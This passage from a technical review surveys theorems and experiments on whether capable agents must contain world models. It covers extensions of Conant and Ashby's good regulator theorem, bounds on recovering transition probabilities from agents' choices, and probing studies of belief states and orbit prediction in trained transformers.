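B is also the most a blind policy can reduce entropy in any situation, not necessarily the one being considered. *Proof Explained* describes a harsher game in which a wrong guess makes the output random among the 31 strings other than 00000. Suppose the computer picks 11110 or 11111 with equal probability. A player who sees the choice uses 1 bit of information to reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind player has to guess, which at best raises the entropy to 3.48 bits, so one bit of observation makes a difference of 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds because B is 0 in this game. If the computer always picked the same string, a blind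 player could enter it every time and keep the entropy at 0.

The theorem improves on the 1970 result by covering controllers that are far from optimal. It also explains when a constant regulator is enough, since B measures how much a controller can reduce entropy without observing anything. But B can be so large that the theorem no longer implies that the controller observed anything. If a single action sends every state to the same outcome, a blind policy can remove all the entropy, so even a perfect result is no evidence of what the controller observed.

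Mutual information is also a weak notion of a model. In the original game, a player who sees the whole string and enters its exact opposite has the full 5 bits of mutual information but does not reduce the entropy. To do well, the player must also know how the computer treats matching strings, and the theorem does not quantify that knowledge.

### How much a policy reveals about its environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, quantify how much a policy reveals about an environment's laws. Their environment has n states and m actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent sees the current state, and its policy assigns one action to each state. Its reward depends on the state and differs between at least two states.

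Suppose an observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning the optimal policy gives this observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, whatever the reward function. The result holds whether the agent maximises total reward over a fixed period, long-run average reward, or a sum that discounts later rewards.

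If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the transition probabilities of two actions in every state where a second policy chooses differently produces an environment in which the second policy is optimal, because it now has exactly the effects that the first had before. Swapping doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, and the environments in which two policies do equally well have zero volume, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the space of possible environments. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of the space, which amounts to log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

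With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, so specifying the optimal one takes 20 bits. But the environment has 40 combinations of state and action, each with 9 free probabilities, since the tenth must make the total equal 1. That is 360 numbers, each of which could take any value between 0 and 1. Recording even one yes-or-no answer about each would take 360 bits, far more than the policy's 20.

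Consider a smaller case with two states, one good and one bad, and two actions. The optimal policy in each state is to take whichever action is more likely to lead to the good state. The policy therefore carries 2 bits, one for each state. Each bit records which action is better, but not whether the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01.

Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimality requires. The phrase slightly overstates the result, because writing the policy as a lookup table with one action per state also takes n log₂ m bits, which meets the bound exactly. They acknowledge that the result does not establish the form of any internal model.

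The figure also depends on what the observer already knows. An observer who knew that the first action was best in every state would learn nothing from seeing an optimal agent take it. The theorem extends to other prior distributions that stay the same when the actions are relabelled. It covers only optimal, deterministic, memoryless policies in fully observable environments. But it requires success at only one goal, while Richens and colleagues (2025) recover much more of the environment from agents that succeed at many.

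### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life, who build and study lifelike systems, have long known of simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reconcile these examples with Conant and Ashby's slogan by changing what it means to have a model.

"A 'Good Regulator Theorem' for Embodied Agents" considers an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps without randomness. An observer chooses a set of good joint states, such as all those in which a room is at a comfortable temperature. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Unlike Conant and Ashby's 1970 definition, this one covers an ordinary thermostat.

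Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 22°C, turns it on at 19°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the heater starts on with the room at 19, 20 or 21°C, or off with the room at 20, 21 or 22°C, the system will always be in one of those six states.

An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 21°C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 22°C. Each belief is a set of possible temperatures, without probabilities. The beliefs also update sensibly. When the reading reaches 22°C, the heater switches off, and the new belief includes the true temperature. The exact reading is lost, but Virgo and colleagues allow updates to lose information.

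They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because these beliefs contain the same information as the collection of safe joint states. The belief attributed to each agent state is the set of environment states paired with it in that collection.

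An observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which collection of safe states to use. The beliefs the observer attributes to the agent depend on these choices, so the theorem offers some support for Steiner's view that a description depends partly on its use. Virgo and colleagues add that the choice isn't arbitrary, since the patterns that make an interpretation possible exist in the system's behaviour.

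Some of the resulting models are trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator, and the theorem attributes to it a belief that the door is in one of the states it will stay in. This belief can never change, because a doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and witness. Most systems of interest fall somewhere between the two, and the theorem does not measure where.

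Conant and Ashby thought their theorem meant that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice, and the doorstop example seems reason enough to do so. Their own theorem also does little to help someone find out what an unfamiliar AI system knows, because the observer in the thermostat example had to know how the room heats and cools before working out the thermostat's beliefs.

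## Theorems and experiments on capable and trained agents

In Virgo and colleagues' thermostat example, the observer had to know how the room heats and cools before working out the thermostat's beliefs. By contrast, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an observer who knows an environment's states but not its laws can work out the laws by giving a capable agent a series of goals and watching what it chooses to do.

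### Reading the laws from an agent's choices

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities with bounded error. Their theorem is therefore about the environment's laws, which the Gooder Regulator Theorem takes as given.

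A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also have alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer. The goal's depth is then the depth of its longest sequence.

Regret here is the gap between an agent's success rate and the best achievable rate, as a fraction of the best rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a regret of 0.1 achieves it 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret is at most δ, called its maximum failure rate, on every goal up to depth n.

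The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot achieves its goal if it first turns left and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it first turns right and the door then opens more than k times in ten pushes. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and its first turn reveals its choice.

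The observer repeats the question with increasing values of k. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, "more than two" has a 62% chance and "at most three" has 65%. The best robot therefore switches from right to left at k = 3, and the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because on either side of it the worse alternative is less than two-thirds as likely as the better one. In general, the switch falls near the median number of openings. A higher failure rate makes the switching point less precise, and more pushes make the estimate finer.

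If P is the true transition probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound at n = 2 is about 0.75, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound falls to 0.11 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201. Each push adds two sub-goals and the first turn adds one, so n = 51 corresponds to 25 pushes and n = 201 to 100.

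The bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any δ below 1. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 would reveal the probability to within 0.05 if it stayed within that failure rate at a depth of about 2,000. For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.001, the bound at n = 201 and δ = 0.1 is 0.003, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

The goal here plays much the same role as Y, the problem revealed later, in Wentworth's theorem. Richens and colleagues need only about n either-or goals for each transition, not every goal of depth n. But these goals are unusual and close to exam questions about probabilities, so it is less surprising that an agent must know the probabilities to do well on them than it would be for ordinary tasks.

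### Why immediate goals are not enough

An agent that cares only about the next state needs no such model. For each set of states it might want to reach, it has to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices imply no bound on any individual transition probability, because if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good whatever the probabilities were.

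This is compatible with Harwood and colleagues' result about optimal policies, because learning which action is best doesn't determine any one probability.

Richens and colleagues also reject the 1970 theorem as evidence of a world model, since the deterministic policy it guarantees could be constant. Their own theorem avoids this problem because no constant policy could do well on both the goals "at most three" and "more than two".

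### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, retraining ten times at each length with different walks. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

Every agent failed some goals completely, so its maximum failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agents kept their *average* regret to 0.04. This is encouraging because no realistic agent will succeed at every goal.

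Asking the same agents deeper questions reduced the error only up to a point. After 10,000 steps of training, the mean error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and levelled off at about 0.031 from depth 200. After only 500 steps of training, it never fell below 0.155. The error probably stopped falling because the procedure can't recover more than an agent has learned. Richens and colleagues had built these agents around explicit models, which they hid from the procedure. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works, but doesn't test whether agents built without a model come to contain one.

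The theorem covers agents built without a model, but it assumes full observation and a deterministic policy. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The information is in the policy, which specifies what the agent would do for every goal after every history, so an enormous lookup table would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues' conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents is right if a model means information about transition probabilities. It doesn't follow that developers must build an explicit model, or that the agent contains a separate component that predicts the future.

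### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail removed the assumption of a deterministic policy in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). The paper proves a similar bound for agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives of every either-or goal achieves at least half of the best possible success while revealing nothing. The bound is looser than the one for deterministic agents. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.19 with 25 pushes and 0.08 with 100.

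Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice for deterministic agents. An observer can ask the robot to choose between one successful push and several failures in a row. With the same sticky door, the best robot prefers three failures (a 34% chance) to one success (30%), but prefers one success to four failures (24%). From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of success is between 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs of successes and failures, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

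The extension to partial observation is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem holds even if the agent can't see anything, but only because the goals refer to the environment's true states and set no deadline. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times. It only has to get the first turn right, and for that it must know the odds. Cifuentes acknowledges that the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment.

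In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies what an agent has to remember under partial observation. The paper cites Wentworth as well as Conant and Ashby. It rules out tests that a constant policy could pass, and it replaces worst-case regret with average regret over a set of tasks, so the result is still informative when an agent fails a few tasks completely.

In Nayebi's setup, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Let p be the event's probability and m its distance from 1/2. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret is

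w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Low regret is stronger evidence that the agent predicts well when an event's probability is far from 0.5 than when it is near 0.5. For an event with probability 0.9, m is 0.4, and a regret of 0.05 means the agent bets wrongly less than 6% of the time. For an event with probability 0.55, the same regret allows it to bet wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so its regret averages 0.44 across the pair. If a tenth of the tests are like this for every pair of histories, its average regret is at least 0.044. An agent that has lower regret must remember at least some of the differences between histories.

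This result extends the second half of Wentworth's proof to agents that are only close to optimal, and it doesn't assume a penalty for using memory. But, as Nayebi stresses, it shows only that an agent must remember the distinctions that its tasks test.

Simple bets also don't reveal how confident the agent is, because it will bet on an event with probability 0.6 just as it will on one with probability 0.9. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets can't in general reveal the probabilities. To recover them, an observer can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds, much as varying the price revealed the posterior in the coin example. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

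Nayebi proves that when an agent faces a mixture of tasks, its memory must register a change in the kind of task if that change reverses the right bet. Nayebi also suggests that such agents need persistent internal variables that resemble emotions, but the proof doesn't show this, since a thermostat with separate summer and winter settings would meet its requirement.

### Knowledge in pieces

Besides averaging regret, one can deal with uneven ability by asking which parts of the environment an agent knows well. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no suboptimal agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed level short of 1 on goals of every depth. Their proof covers only deterministic agents that ignore their history, and such an agent can't follow an instruction to do one thing on its first visit to a state and something else on its second. The result doesn't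 undermine the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which allows agents to remember and fixes a maximum depth, but it does suggest that the theorem's main assumption will be hard to satisfy at great depths.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In their experiments with n = 100, the error bound is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier theorem. The advantage is largest when δ is small, because part of the new bound is proportional to δ and does not shrink as n grows. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound never falls below 0.03.

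They also tested the certificates in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops.

The main drawback is that the certificate requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. An observer can therefore use the method to check an agent against a known simulator, but not to learn the laws of an unfamiliar environment. The method still assumes full observation and a deterministic policy.

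### Looking inside trained networks

All of these theorems start from what an agent can do. Researchers must measure a particular network to learn whether it meets the theorems' conditions, where in the network the information is, and what form it takes.

Testing whether a trained network contains a world model requires a definition of one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) says that a network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, turns its internal activity into a simplified description of the world. Researchers usually find such a function by probing, which means recording the network's activity on many inputs and fitting a simple function that predicts some feature of the world from that activity.

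A successful probe may mean very little, because the feature might have been just as easy to read from the raw input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could extract it from the input. They call it "emergent" if no such function could extract it from the output either, which excludes cases like a network trained to rate the mood of a text, since it will obviously represent mood.

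Neither condition shows that the network uses the model, so Li and colleagues also define a "causal" world model, whose state predicts some aspect of the output. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing that neuron at one value made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at another made it write negative ones. A theorem about behaviour could not have located that neuron or shown what it does.

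Li and colleagues take some inspiration from Conant and Ashby's idea of a model as an isomorphism, but they see little direct use for the 1970 theorem because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". They also deny that perfect performance implies a world model, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. Their definition of a world model covers the state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions for later work. A network could therefore satisfy the definition without containing the transition probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover.

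### A network that holds a posterior

According to the Gooder Regulator Theorem, a regulator's memory must encode the posterior under certain conditions. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found a posterior encoded inside transformers, though they had predicted this from a separate theory of optimal prediction.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from a process that moves at random between hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a posterior over those states and update it after each symbol. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each posterior is a point in a triangle, and the possible posteriors form a fractal. They used linear regression to look for these points in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In a stream of 64 numbers,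 they found a flat two-dimensional slice that closely reproduced the fractal.

A regression with enough input variables can sometimes produce a pattern that isn't there. But the fractal emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture alone. It also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

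By Li and colleagues' standards, a process called Random-Random-XOR provides better evidence than Mess3. In Mess3, posteriors that are far apart also tend to give different predictions for the next symbol, so the network's output already contains much of the same information. Random-Random-XOR produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer has 36 possible posteriors, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit.

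The transformer kept these posteriors apart anyway. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the true posteriors with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Shai and colleagues found the posteriors when they combined all the layers, but not in the final layer, where only the next prediction matters. So training a network only to predict the next symbol can lead it to keep information that matters only for predicting later symbols.

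These were tiny artificial processes whose hidden states the researchers knew in advance. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text, so the test is much harder to run on a large language model. Also, a regression can show only that the information is present. Showing that the network uses it requires an intervention like the one on the review-writing network.

### A network that predicts orbits without learning gravity

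Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested how a network uses what it has learned. They gave trained networks small amounts of data about a new task and looked at how the networks generalised from it. A network that has learned a world model should generalise in ways that fit that model.

The simplest version of the test gives every state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network (trains it a little further) on a few labelled examples, repeating this many times with new labels. One score measures how often the network gives the same label to two inputs that share a state, and a second measures how often it gives different labels to inputs from different states. Both are necessary because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

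Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometric patterns, but Newton explained them with forces that also apply to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict them accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor. The formula that best described those predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the set of solar systems they used. This suggests that the transformer had learned a collection of shortcuts.

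The network may have contained the information without fine-tuning drawing on it. Even so, a scientist who knows Newton's laws can apply them to a new problem after seeing a few examples, and this network couldn't. The result also doesn't conflict with the theorem about general agents, because predicting positions is a single task and training on it didn't require the network to represent forces.

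The two kinds of measurement can disagree about similar networks, as studies of the board game Othello show. Earlier researchers trained a network on sequences of Othello moves and found that a probe could read the board state from its activity. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks generalise mainly by which moves are legal next, so they tend to treat different boards alike when the legal moves are the same. Both findings can be correct. Li and colleagues note that the earlier network relied on brittle rules of thumb even though it contained a model of the board. The difference matters in practice because the networks that did better on Vafa and colleagues' tests also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the state of the world.
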